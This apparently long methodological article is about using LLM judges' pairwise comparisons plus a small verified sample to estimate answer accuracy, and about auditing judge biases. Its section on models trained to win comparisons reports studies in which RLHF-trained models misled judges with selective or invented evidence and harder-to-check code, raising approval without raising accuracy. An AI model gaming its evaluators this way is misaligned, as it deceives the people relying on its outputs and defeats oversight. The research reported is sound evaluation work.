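*Another model* is the usual opponent. The best opponent makes its mistakes on different questions from the target, which favors a model from another company. It should also be good enough to produce plausible wrong answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) included some deliberately unhelpful answers, and a grader scored ordinary answers above them 98.2% of the time. A wrong answer from the target would probably beat such an opponent almost as often as a right one, so a win would be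 little evidence of correctness.

*A second answer from the target* is convenient because it requires no other model. If the evaluator shuffles the order of the two answers, the original answer will win half of these comparisons on average, whether the questions are easy or hard. The comparisons can therefore show that the target was lucky or unlucky with a particular answer, but not that a question was easy. If the target gives the same answer every time, there is nothing to compare.

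*An answer of known correctness* is the only opponent whose win rate can give the level of accuracy. Against correct answers, the target wins with probability W = bθ + (1 − a)(1 − θ), so

θ = (W − 1 + a)/(a + b − 1).

An evaluator still needs verified answers to find a and b, but having a correct answer to every question often makes comparisons unnecessary. Known answers are more useful for questions with many valid solutions, such as proofs, where a grader can use one as a guide. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), showing a reference answer to models acting as graders raised their average agreement with human preferences from 67.8% to 73.6% for 11 open models, and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The graders scored one answer at a time.

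No opponent helps much when both answers are usually right. If two models are each 95% accurate and make independent mistakes, only 9.5% of their pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. The win rate still differs by 35 points between right and wrong answers, but so few answers are wrong that the correlation between winning and being correct is only 0.15, compared with 0.35 for two models that are right half the time. Replacing easy questions with harder ones would raise the correlation, but it would also change the population of questions, and therefore the accuracy the evaluator is trying to estimate.

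### Wording, ties and confidence

Graders asked which answer is better may weigh correctness against other qualities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. Even when two models chose different overall winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Much of the disagreement came from how they weighted the attributes. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Asking which answer is more likely to be correct should remove that source of disagreement, but not all disagreement, since models that chose different overall winners agreed on which final answer was more correct only 66% of the time.

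The output people prefer may not be correct. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* that an application can look better than its rival and still be broken. They collected human preferences between websites and separately checked whether computer games met users' requirements.

A tie option lets the grader report that it sees no difference instead of guessing. Ties can be common when the models are close. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientists' requests, the two strongest systems tied on 39.1% of 534 pairs. But graders may rarely use the option. Landesberg's grader, GPT-5, declared a tie in only 3.9% of direct comparisons. A plain tie also doesn't show whether both answers look right or both look wrong, so it is worth offering those as separate options. How much precision ties add depends on how the evaluator later combines them with the verified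 answers.

A grader's confidence is easy to record and useful, because a 95% chance that answer A is better carries more information than a bare choice of A. Landesberg compared asking a model to state this probability with calculating it from the model's internal probabilities for the next word. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.12 on average, and the internal ones by 0.27. Confidence can still serve as a proxy despite errors of this size if it rises and falls with correctness, since the verified answers can be used to correct its scale.

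### Experts, crowds and models as graders

Experts probably make the best graders, but paying them to compare answers is rarely the best use of the money. A specialist who compares two answers to a medical question has to do much of the work of verifying one of them, and verification is more useful than a comparison.

Crowd workers are cheaper, and comparisons suit them when the aim is to measure opinion. *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) simulated crowds that either labeled items one at a time, with a majority vote, or compared them in pairs. Comparing pairs gave more accurate results under most conditions. But the study dealt with subjective qualities, such as the toxicity of a comment, and treated the average opinion as the truth, whereas the average opinion on a technical question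 can be wrong.

Models therefore have to make most of the comparisons. In one of Landesberg's tests, GPT-5 used about 1,550 tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for model use) per comparison. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each comparison would cost about 1.5 cents. Long answers or extended reasoning could easily multiply that cost by ten, but it would still be small compared with a specialist's fee.

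Researchers often use agreement rates as evidence that graders are reliable. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, reports that three cheap model graders agreed with one another on 72–77% of outcomes. Experts agreed with the main grader on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. For human graders on related judgments, the paper cites 64.7% agreement. So models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. This suggests that the model graders share people's preferences, but not that their judgments are correct, since two graders can agree because both missed the same error.

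### How accurate current graders are

Measuring a directly requires pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) consists of such pairs, built from difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. At the time, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. To show how much has changed, the table gives September 2026 results from Cao and colleagues for the accuracy of some of their graders on JudgeBench and on two other sets of pairs, one based largely on correctness (PPE Best-of-K) and one on human preferences (PPE Human).

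| Grader | JudgeBench | PPE Best-of-K | PPE Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 80.9% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 78.6% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2% | 67.0% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 66.9% | 62.8% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.1% | 50.1% | 48.9% |

Apart from the tiny model in the last row, these graders match human preferences about equally well, but their accuracy on JudgeBench ranges from 67% to 94%. How well a grader predicts human preferences is therefore a poor guide to whether it can recognize a correct answer. Size is also a poor guide, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters beat the far larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The 21 graders did not include the flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the best available grader may well be better than Kimi-K3.

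A grader can also use too little computation to tell which answer is correct. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a grader that compares numerical summaries of the texts instead of reasoning about them. It scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, which is indistinguishable from chance.

High scores on JudgeBench may not carry over to harder work. A strong grader can probably solve many of the JudgeBench questions itself, which makes the right answer easy to pick. Wrong answers can also be more persuasive than the ones in JudgeBench. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven graders on JudgeBench and on JudgeBench-Pro, a version with features added to mislead them. They counted a verdict as right only if the grader chose the correct answer in both orders, which would happen 25% of the time with random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 86.8% to 71.4%, while Claude Haiku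 4.5 fell from 66.4% to 15.6%. Two graders with respectable scores on ordinary pairs can therefore have very different values of a when the wrong answers are misleading.

Graders have particular trouble with omissions. Li and colleagues also planted errors in correct answers, including answers to medical exam questions. In one hard set, 30 of the wrong answers were missing an important qualification. On these, the seven graders chose the complete answer only 33–57% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best grader overall, did so 37% of the time. The sample is small, but the result is worrying for anyone evaluating medical answers, because advice that leaves out an exception can be dangerous.

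### Comparing answers or grading them separately

An evaluator could instead have the grader score each answer on its own. Remeli and Hardt's results favored comparisons mainly when the grader was weak. Studies of individual pairs give a clearer reason to compare answers, because they find that separate scores often tie. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs both by direct comparison and by separate scores.

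| Method | Tied pairs | Agreement with the reference, ties excluded | Agreement, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% |

When GPT-5 gave two answers the same score but the reference favored one, direct comparison still picked the favored answer 78.5% of the time. Its comparisons evidently captured differences that its scores did not. The reference was a stored quality score, not verified correctness. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which used model graders to judge attempts at a simulated landing task, found the same problem. One grader's scores tied on half of the pairs, but its rankings tied on only 2.7%.

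People show a similar pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for those built from ratings. But the comparisons gave only the paintings' relative quality, so Zhao and colleagues used ratings that the experts agreed on to set the scale.

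A tie can be better than a wrong judgment. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), graders judged which of two responses used a person's history more appropriately. When they compared the responses directly, they were right 89.0% of the time. When they scored each response separately, the scores favored the right response in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and favored the wrong one in only about 1%. Direct comparison gave more right answers but also about ten times as many wrong ones.

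Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues for deriving comparisons from scores alone. GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model, scored 480 answers one at a time, and its scores correlated with the reference at only 0.39. Sood then paired the answers and looked only at which had the higher score. When the scores differed, their order matched the reference 73.6% of the time. Sood concludes that the grader is more useful for ordering answers than for measuring them.

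The contrast between the correlation of 0.39 and the 73.6% agreement is much weaker than it looks. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so both figures measure how well one model agrees with another. The 73.6% also excludes ties, and counting each tie as half lowers it to 64.1%. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.39 would imply agreement on 63% of pairs, so the two figures describe nearly the same relationship on different scales. The grader never compared two answers directly, and most of the pairs were answers to different questions. Sood checked 49 pairs that answered the same question. The scores differed in 26 of them and favored the correct answer in 22, but in 18 of those 22 the other answer was deliberately unhelpful. In the remaining eight of the 26 pairs, the scores were right four times.

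There is also good evidence against comparisons. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave lower-quality answers distracting features that graders like. This flipped about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of absolute scores. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, likewise found that comparing two answers side by side amplifies a grader's preference for longer answers and an authoritative tone. They reduced this bias by having the grader assess each answer separately before comparing them.

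Pairwise comparison can also do worse than separate scoring at picking the best of several answers. When Landesberg had GPT-5 pick the best of four answers by comparing every pair, it achieved 68.6% of the possible improvement over a random pick. When it scored each answer separately, it achieved 79.8% and used half as many tokens. This test covered only 40 questions, but a smaller model did better with separate scoring too, on 100 questions. Separate grading can work well when experts have written a detailed marking scheme. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 as a grader passed 66.3% of items, and legal experts passed 67.7%.

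Separate grades can also improve accuracy estimates by revealing that the verified questions were unusually easy. Landesberg found that 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between questions and only 26% was between answers to the same question, though this makes it harder to choose the best answer to one question. Comparisons between two models largely cancel out a question's difficulty, as in the Rasch model. On 512 mathematics problems with known answers, separate scores had a correlation of 0.38 with correctness overall and 0.30 among answers to the same problem.

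It makes sense to collect both the probability that each answer is correct and a comparison of the answers. Both can be requested in a single prompt, in that order, with only a few extra tokens. Checking them against the verified answers will show which is the better proxy for correctness.

### From several comparisons to one number

The simplest proxy for an answer's correctness is the share of its comparisons that it won, with ties counted as half a win. If the grader gave probabilities, the evaluator can average those instead, which keeps the difference between narrow and clear wins. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a grader's single most likely verdict with the average of its possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

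More comparisons make the proxy less noisy, with diminishing returns. Let ρ₁ be the correlation between winning one comparison and being correct, and let c be the correlation between two comparisons of the same answer. If all the comparisons are equally informative, the average of K of them has a correlation with correctness of

ρ_K = ρ₁ √(K / (1 + (K − 1)c)).

In the example with models A and B, ρ₁ is about 0.28. The table shows what repetition adds for two illustrative values of c.

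| Comparisons per answer | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| No limit | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Asking the same grader about the same pair again tends to give a high c, because the grader repeats its mistakes. Using new opponents or graders from other companies should lower c. Four comparisons with different opponents can therefore be more informative than any number of repeats. Landesberg's results on repeated scoring are consistent with this. Averaging five scores per answer instead of taking one raised the chance of picking the best of four answers only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when they were close, gave 51.0% for less than half the cost.

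The evaluator has to use the same rule for collecting comparisons on verified and unverified questions. If verified answers get eight comparisons each and unverified answers get two, the two sets of proxies will behave differently, and what the evaluator learns from one will not apply to the other.

### A plan for 1,000 medical questions

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 open-ended medical questions and can pay a specialist to check 100 answers. We assume that each check costs $50 (15 minutes at $200 an hour) and that tokens cost $10 per million.

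1. **Draw the 100 questions at random**, before looking at any answers. Choosing them more cleverly is possible, but it needs weights.
2. **Collect the answers.** The target answers every question once, and so do four opponents from different companies, none of them hopeless. At 1,000 tokens each, the opponents' 4,000 answers cost $40.
3. **Have the specialist check the target's 100 answers** without seeing any grader's verdict. If time allows, the specialist should also check one opponent's answers to the same questions, which goes faster because the questions are already familiar. With the shares from the earlier example, about 40 of the 100 pairs would be discriminative, enough to estimate a to within about 11 points.
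4. **Write the prompt.** It asks for the probability that each answer is medically correct, and then for the probability that the target's answer is the more correct of the two. Answers carry no model names. The prompt states that leaving out an exception or warning that would change the advice counts as an error. This may not cure graders' blindness to omissions, but it costs nothing.
5. **Try two graders on the 100 checked questions.** Each compares the target's answer with all four opponents, in both orders, which makes 1,600 comparisons and costs about $25. Keep the grader whose proxy has the higher correlation with correctness. Picking the winner on the same 100 questions flatters it slightly, which hardly matters with two candidates but would with twenty.
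6. **Run the chosen grader on the other 900 questions**, with the same prompt, opponents and model version. These 7,200 comparisons cost about $110.

Each answer now has eight probabilities. Averaging the two orders leaves one per opponent, as in these invented cases:

| Question | Against the four opponents | Mean probability | Share won | Specialist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92, 0.85, 0.60, 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.00 | Correct |
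| 2 | 0.20, 0.35, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.00 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.55, 0.48, 0.52, 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.63 | Not checked |

The mean is usually the better proxy, as the third answer shows. The grader could barely tell the answers apart, yet a share of 0.63 suggests a modest lead.

Before step 6, the evaluator should look at the correlation from step 5. On 100 questions its standard error is about 0.1, so a correlation of 0.4 is clearly real, but one of 0.1 may be due to chance. Even a fairly weak correlation can justify continuing, because the specialist's checks cost $5,000 and the comparisons on the remaining questions cost only about as much as two more checks.

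## Finding systematic bias in the comparisons

Random mistakes that a grader makes equally often for every model shrink the measured differences between models but don't create false ones. In the win-rate formula, such mistakes pull a toward 0.5. If a falls from 0.85 to 0.70, a ten-point lead in accuracy gives a win rate of 0.52 instead of 0.535, and the evaluator needs about three times as many comparisons to detect it. Mistakes that depend on which model wrote the answer do more harm, because they can make equally accurate models look different. The formula represents these mistakes with two tilts, b on ties and d on discriminative pairs.

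Mistakes that depend on the kind of question can also create a false difference, even if the grader favors neither model. Suppose that half of the questions are proofs, where A is 20 points more accurate than B, and half are calculations, where B is 20 points more accurate. Overall, the models are equally accurate. If the grader's pairwise accuracy is 0.55 on proofs and 0.95 on calculations, A's win rate is

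0.5 + ½(0.05 × 0.20) − ½(0.45 × 0.20) = 0.46.

B comes out ahead because the grader can recognize a good calculation but not a good proof.

An evaluator cannot detect such biases from the comparisons alone. *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2026) studies people comparing other people, such as job applicants. It treats each person's perceived score as the sum of true skill and a bias shared by everyone in the same group. Comparisons depend only on the sum, so they cannot separate skill from bias. Ahnert and colleagues separate the two by assuming that skill is unrelated to group membership. An evaluator cannot make the equivalent assumption that two companies' models are equally good.

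Consistency does not rule out bias either. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), which compares videos edited by people with videos edited by AI, the human versions won 55.6% of comparisons when they came first and 20.2% when they came second. Yet one of the graders, Gemini-3-pro, agreed with itself on 83–87% of pairs when it judged them again in the same order. Repetition reveals only the random part of a grader's error, but that is still useful with groups of graders. If their forced choices split evenly, the graders may hold firm and opposite views, or they may all be guessing. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that asking each grader twice separates the two cases, because a grader who is guessing reverses half the time.

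### Order of presentation

Swapping the order of two answers cannot change which one is better, so a grader that changes its verdict after a swap must have been wrong at least once. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested four model graders this way, using summaries of 200 news articles and keeping the summaries to about the same length. When the graders had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's, with the other two graders in between.

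Graders usually preferred whichever summary was next to the article, which was the first one if the article came first and the second one if it came last. When the article moved to the end, DeepSeek-V3.1 switched from a very strong preference for the first summary to a clear preference for the second. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a grader's order bias on one prompt will hold for another.

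*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older open models and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed. Guessing alone can't produce a rate that high. If a grader picks a given answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

Order sometimes has only a small effect. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), graders ranked five responses at a time, and the response in each position came first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, where no bias would give 20%. Zarei and colleagues' summaries were very similar, so little besides order could affect the choice.

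Shuffling the order keeps this bias from favoring either model, but the bias still makes the grader less accurate. Suppose a grader automatically picks the first answer in 40% of pairs and judges the rest with an accuracy of 0.85. With random order, its overall accuracy a falls to 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.71. But if the target's answer always comes first, the target will win 70% of its comparisons against an equally good opponent.

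### Length and formatting

Longer answers tend to win comparisons. When Zarei and colleagues let the models write summaries of any length, the longer one won about 74% of the time. When they held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one won about 57% of the time. Some of the original preference may have been reasonable, since a longer summary can cover more of the article.

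Data from human graders have the same problem. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people chose the better of two outputs 66.9% of the time, while always picking the longer one would have been right 99.3% of the time. Because length and quality were so closely linked, we can't tell from the votes which of them people were responding to. In a follow-up, 12 annotators judged the pairs again with the lengths reversed, but according to the paper, even this does not fully separate length bias from real differences in quality.

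*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating style. The researchers had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as wordiness, and then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions were model rewrites. Models preferred the version with lists or other structure 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, the models disagreed with the majority of three human judges in 39.4% of cases.

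However, human preference is a questionable standard for measuring bias when the goal is to estimate accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that two people preferred answers formatted with headings and lists 57% of the time, and that four of five model graders preferred them 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The paper counts only the difference between the graders and the people as bias, because formatting can make an answer easier to read. For estimating accuracy, the whole preference for formatting is bias unless formatted answers are also more likely to be correct.

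*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested graders on questions about images, using a set in which the more informative-looking answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs. The graders were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. A grader that ignored the image and always chose the more informative-looking answer would have scored 68% and then 50%, so the first result is weak evidence that the graders could recognize a correct answer.

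### A grader's preference for its own family

A grader that often prefers answers from its own model family may be biased, or those answers may be better. Awuni and colleagues separated these two explanations using graders and answers from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No grader judged its own answers, so any answers it judged from its own family came from another model in that family.

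Awuni and colleagues measured how much graders favor their own model family by holding the answers fixed and changing the grader. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen grader and 54.4% with the other three. Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi grader and 42.1% with the others. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points from a related grader. Gemma gained 8.4 points and Llama 3.4, for an average of 6.7 across the four families. A more obvious measure, how much more often a grader picks its own family than it picks the others, gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but it mostly reflected which families gave good answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

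Converting win rates into accuracy magnifies a shift of that size. With a = 0.85, the formula divides by 0.35, so 6.7 points of favoritism would look like 19 points of accuracy.

The family effect probably comes from familiarity. The graders could predict text from their own family much more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Familiarity would explain why hiding the models' names hardly helps. When *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank medical answers that included their own, hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

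Stronger graders may behave differently. The panel in *Who Judges Matters* matched the human consensus on only 57.1% of items, so its members often had little else to base their judgments on. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found exceptions among older models. Two Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted.

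### Unsupported citations and agreement with the user

Graders may reward citations without checking them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people comparing chatbots that search the web. For about 800 conversations, a model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In a Bradley–Terry fit, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones had 0.273, so the two kinds were almost equally associated with winning. This suggests that voters rarely followed the links, though it doesn't prove that irrelevant citations won votes, since answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

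Graders can also favor an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions that stated an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and compared neutral answers with flattering ones. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75–85% of the time. In an accuracy test, this bias is a problem for questions with a false premise, because a model that readily agrees with the user will win comparisons it should lose.

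A user's opinion sways a grader less when the grader compares the answers from outside the conversation. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models abandoned their original answer 84.5% of the time when a user casually but confidently asserted another one. When they judged the two answers side by side, they chose the alternative 43.6% of the time and were better at telling when the original was wrong. If a question makes sense without the user's opinion, the evaluator can also delete the opinion from the grader's prompt.

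### Errors that the grader and the target share

Models trained on similar text can learn the same misconceptions, so a grader may accept a wrong answer that it would also have given, as in the study of correlated errors. This bias is harder to find than a preference for longer answers because it isn't tied to a visible feature of the answer that can be measured.

Asking the grader to solve the problem itself helps in some cases. Zhou tested this on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. A grader told to recompute the solution while checking it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one provided. In the usual setup, seeing a plausible solution evidently kept the grader from solving the problem independently.

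The remedy worked so well because the grader could solve about 93% of these problems. When a question is too hard for the grader, committing to its own answer first may lead it to reject a correct answer that differs from its own. If it independently makes the same mistake as the target, it will accept the wrong answer, and its judgment will appear even better justified. Committing first therefore removes the influence of the displayed answer but not the errors that both models would make anyway.

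### Models trained to win comparisons

The biases above exist before anyone tries to exploit them. Training a model on a grader's preferences can make it more convincing without making it more accurate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the effect on people. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model to score well with a second model that imitates human judgments. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They paid people to judge whether outputs from before and after training were correct, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program. Training barely changed the correctness of the outputs in any of the three setups.

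| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preference votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The trained model defended wrong answers about the stories with selective or invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for.

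These results are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they first appear. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so training could reward persuasive arguments but not correct ones. When they repeated the first setup with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two setups, and they don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

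The original experiment may still be realistic for questions whose answers nobody can easily verify. On those questions, the grader may be about as unable to reward correctness as a reward model that never saw the story. These are also the questions for which an evaluator most wants to use comparisons.

In Zhou's experiment, training raised a judge's approval of a model's answers to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. The experiment avoids the main flaw because the judge had access to the whole problem. In a control, rewarding the same model for matching the true answer slightly raised its accuracy and did not inflate the judge's approval. Before the model was trained on the judge's verdicts, the judge accepted right answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Afterward, the difference was 6 points, so the judge's approval carried very little information about correctness. The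 judge evaluated single answers, but its comparisons would probably have become less informative too.

The gap between approval and accuracy is at most 1 − θ, because a judge cannot wrongly approve more answers than the model gets wrong. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, which raised its starting accuracy to 84%, training opened a gap of only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model began at 89%, approval stayed below accuracy.

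What the grader can see also affects what training exploits. Extra code is less likely to raise a website's score when the grader sees whether the site works. Chi and colleagues trained a website-building model with either a reward model that read the code or one that saw a recording of an AI agent using the site. The recording-based reward led to 35.7% less code and a build failure rate 7.2 points lower, with websites of comparable quality.

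### An audit

An evaluator can start looking for bias without checking whether any answers are correct. Showing the judge a few hundred pairs in both orders, and some of them twice in the same order, separates order bias from random error. If verdicts reverse 15% of the time when a pair is repeated in the same order and 40% of the time when its order is swapped, order bias accounts for most of the reversals after a swap.

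When the questions have short final answers, b can also be partly measured without checking which answers are correct. If both models give the same final answer, they are both right or both wrong, so any consistent preference between them is bias. About 540 such pairs give an 80% chance of detecting b = 0.44, the bias that reversed the ranking of the two models in the earlier example. These pairs can't reveal a bias that appears only when the models give different wrong answers.

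Estimating a requires verified answers. The evaluator draws pairs at random and pays someone who hasn't seen the grader's verdicts to check both answers. The discriminative pairs then go into groups, according to which model was right and what kind of question it was. In each group, a is the share in which the grader chose the correct answer, and its standard error follows from the same formula as for accuracy. To compare two groups, the evaluator calculates

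z = (a₁ − a₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

and treats a value beyond ±1.96 as evidence of a real difference. With many groups, the threshold should be stricter, because one comparison in twenty will cross it by chance.

*Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak et al., 2026) uses the same test to check whether software orders pairs of people equally accurately across demographic groups. It applies the test to groups of at least 30 pairs, which is enough for the formula to work but not enough to find most biases. With 30 pairs in each group, the test would detect a difference between a = 0.85 and a = 0.70 only about 29% of the time. The next table shows how many pairs it takes to raise that to 80%, assuming, as in the earlier example, that only A is right in 25% of pairs and only B is right in 15%.

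| What the evaluator wants to know | Discriminative pairs | Random pairs to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Is a 0.85 overall, and not 0.70? | 64 | 160 |
| Is a 0.85 on one kind of question and 0.70 on another, equally common kind? | 118 of each kind | 590 |
| Is a 0.85 when only A is right and 0.70 when only B is right? | 167 and 100 | 670 |

The 100 verified pairs in the medical plan would give a rough value of *a* but could not show whether the grader treats the two models alike, because the 95% intervals would be about ±14 points for pairs where only A is right and ±18 points for pairs where only B is right.

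The audit needs fewer verifications if it skips pairs with matching final answers, because none of them can be discriminative. If two correct answers always match, this rules out at least 45% of the pairs in the example and cuts the verifications from 670 to about 370. It does not work for proofs or long medical advice, which have no short final answer to compare.

A style experiment can find smaller effects because it compares each pair with an altered version of itself. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes such an experiment for mathematics, which uses a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and the same correct answer padded to about 477. If length doesn't influence the grader, it should prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often. An evaluator can also pad the wrong answer to test directly whether length can hide an error.

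The same approach works for headings, flattery and irrelevant citations. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) excludes pairs with very different lengths when it tests other features, so that length doesn't distort the result. Someone also has to check that the rewriting didn't change whether the answer is correct. The experiment should cover both discriminative pairs and ties, because repetitive text (the echo described earlier) strongly affected one grader's choices on ties but had little effect when one answer was wrong.

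### What each remedy removes

Swapping the order of the two answers and averaging the verdicts keeps a grader's preference for one position from favoring either model. When the verdicts conflict, the pair counts as a tie, and any real preference between the answers is lost. The verdicts conflicted on more than half of the pairs in Awuni and colleagues' data. Zarei and colleagues reduced conflicts between the two orders by 44–65% by letting graders call a pair equal and having them assess it criterion by criterion. This made the graders more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. Swapping also has no effect on biases related to the answer itself, such as its length or the model family that produced it.

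**Style terms** in the Bradley–Terry fit adjust for visible features. The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + w·x)),

where x is the difference between the two answers in length, headings or other features, and w is how strongly each one goes with winning. This removes the average advantage of the features that the evaluator thought to include. It leaves everything else, such as a persuasive but false argument.

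Adjusting for length can also remove real signal. Suppose that A's raw lead over B is 0.40, a win rate of 60%. Its answers are one unit longer on average, and the fitted weight for length is 0.30, so the adjusted lead is 0.10, a win rate of 52%. But if half of that weight exists because longer answers include necessary exceptions and are more often correct, the adjustment should have been only 0.15, leaving a lead of 0.25 and a win rate of 56%. The votes alone are not enough to divide the weight, but a style experiment with correctness held fixed measures only the part unrelated to correctness.

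Removing a bias does not necessarily make the grader better. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found and deleted the internal signal that carries length bias in model graders. The measured bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, but the graders agreed with human labels no more often than before.

Mixed panels of graders dilute preferences specific to one model family. If one of four graders is related to a model, an average family advantage of 6.7 points shrinks to about 1.7. A model with no relative on the panel is still at a small disadvantage against one that has a relative there. Leaving out any grader related to either model avoids this. *Who Judges Matters* found that the choice of panel members changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced by family.

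Panels do little to correct preferences and errors that their members share. *Opening LLM Judges* found that the length signal from one grader could shift the scores of another, so a panel of different models may still favor long answers. Zhou required unanimous approval from graders from three model families, but after training, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Its strictest member alone accepted 57%, so the other two rejected almost none of the wrong answers that it had accepted.

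## Combining comparisons with a small set of verified answers

An evaluator who has verified a random sample of answers doesn't need an unbiased grader. This matters because audits miss some of a grader's biases, and remedies don't remove all the biases that audits find.

### An estimate that a biased grader cannot shift

Suppose the evaluator draws n questions at random from a pool and verifies the target's answers to them. For N further questions from the same pool, there are only comparisons. Every answer in both groups has a proxy P, such as the share of its comparisons that it won. Let C̄_n be the fraction correct among the verified answers, P̄_n their mean proxy, and P̄_N the mean proxy on the other N questions. The combined estimate is

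θ̂ = C̄_n + λ(P̄_N − P̄_n),

where λ controls how strongly the comparisons adjust the result.

For example, suppose 128 of 200 verified answers (64%) are correct. Those 200 answers won 56% of their comparisons on average, while the answers to the other 5,000 questions won 53%. The target therefore seems to have done slightly better on the verified questions than on the rest. With λ = 0.94, the estimate drops by 2.8 points to 61.2%.

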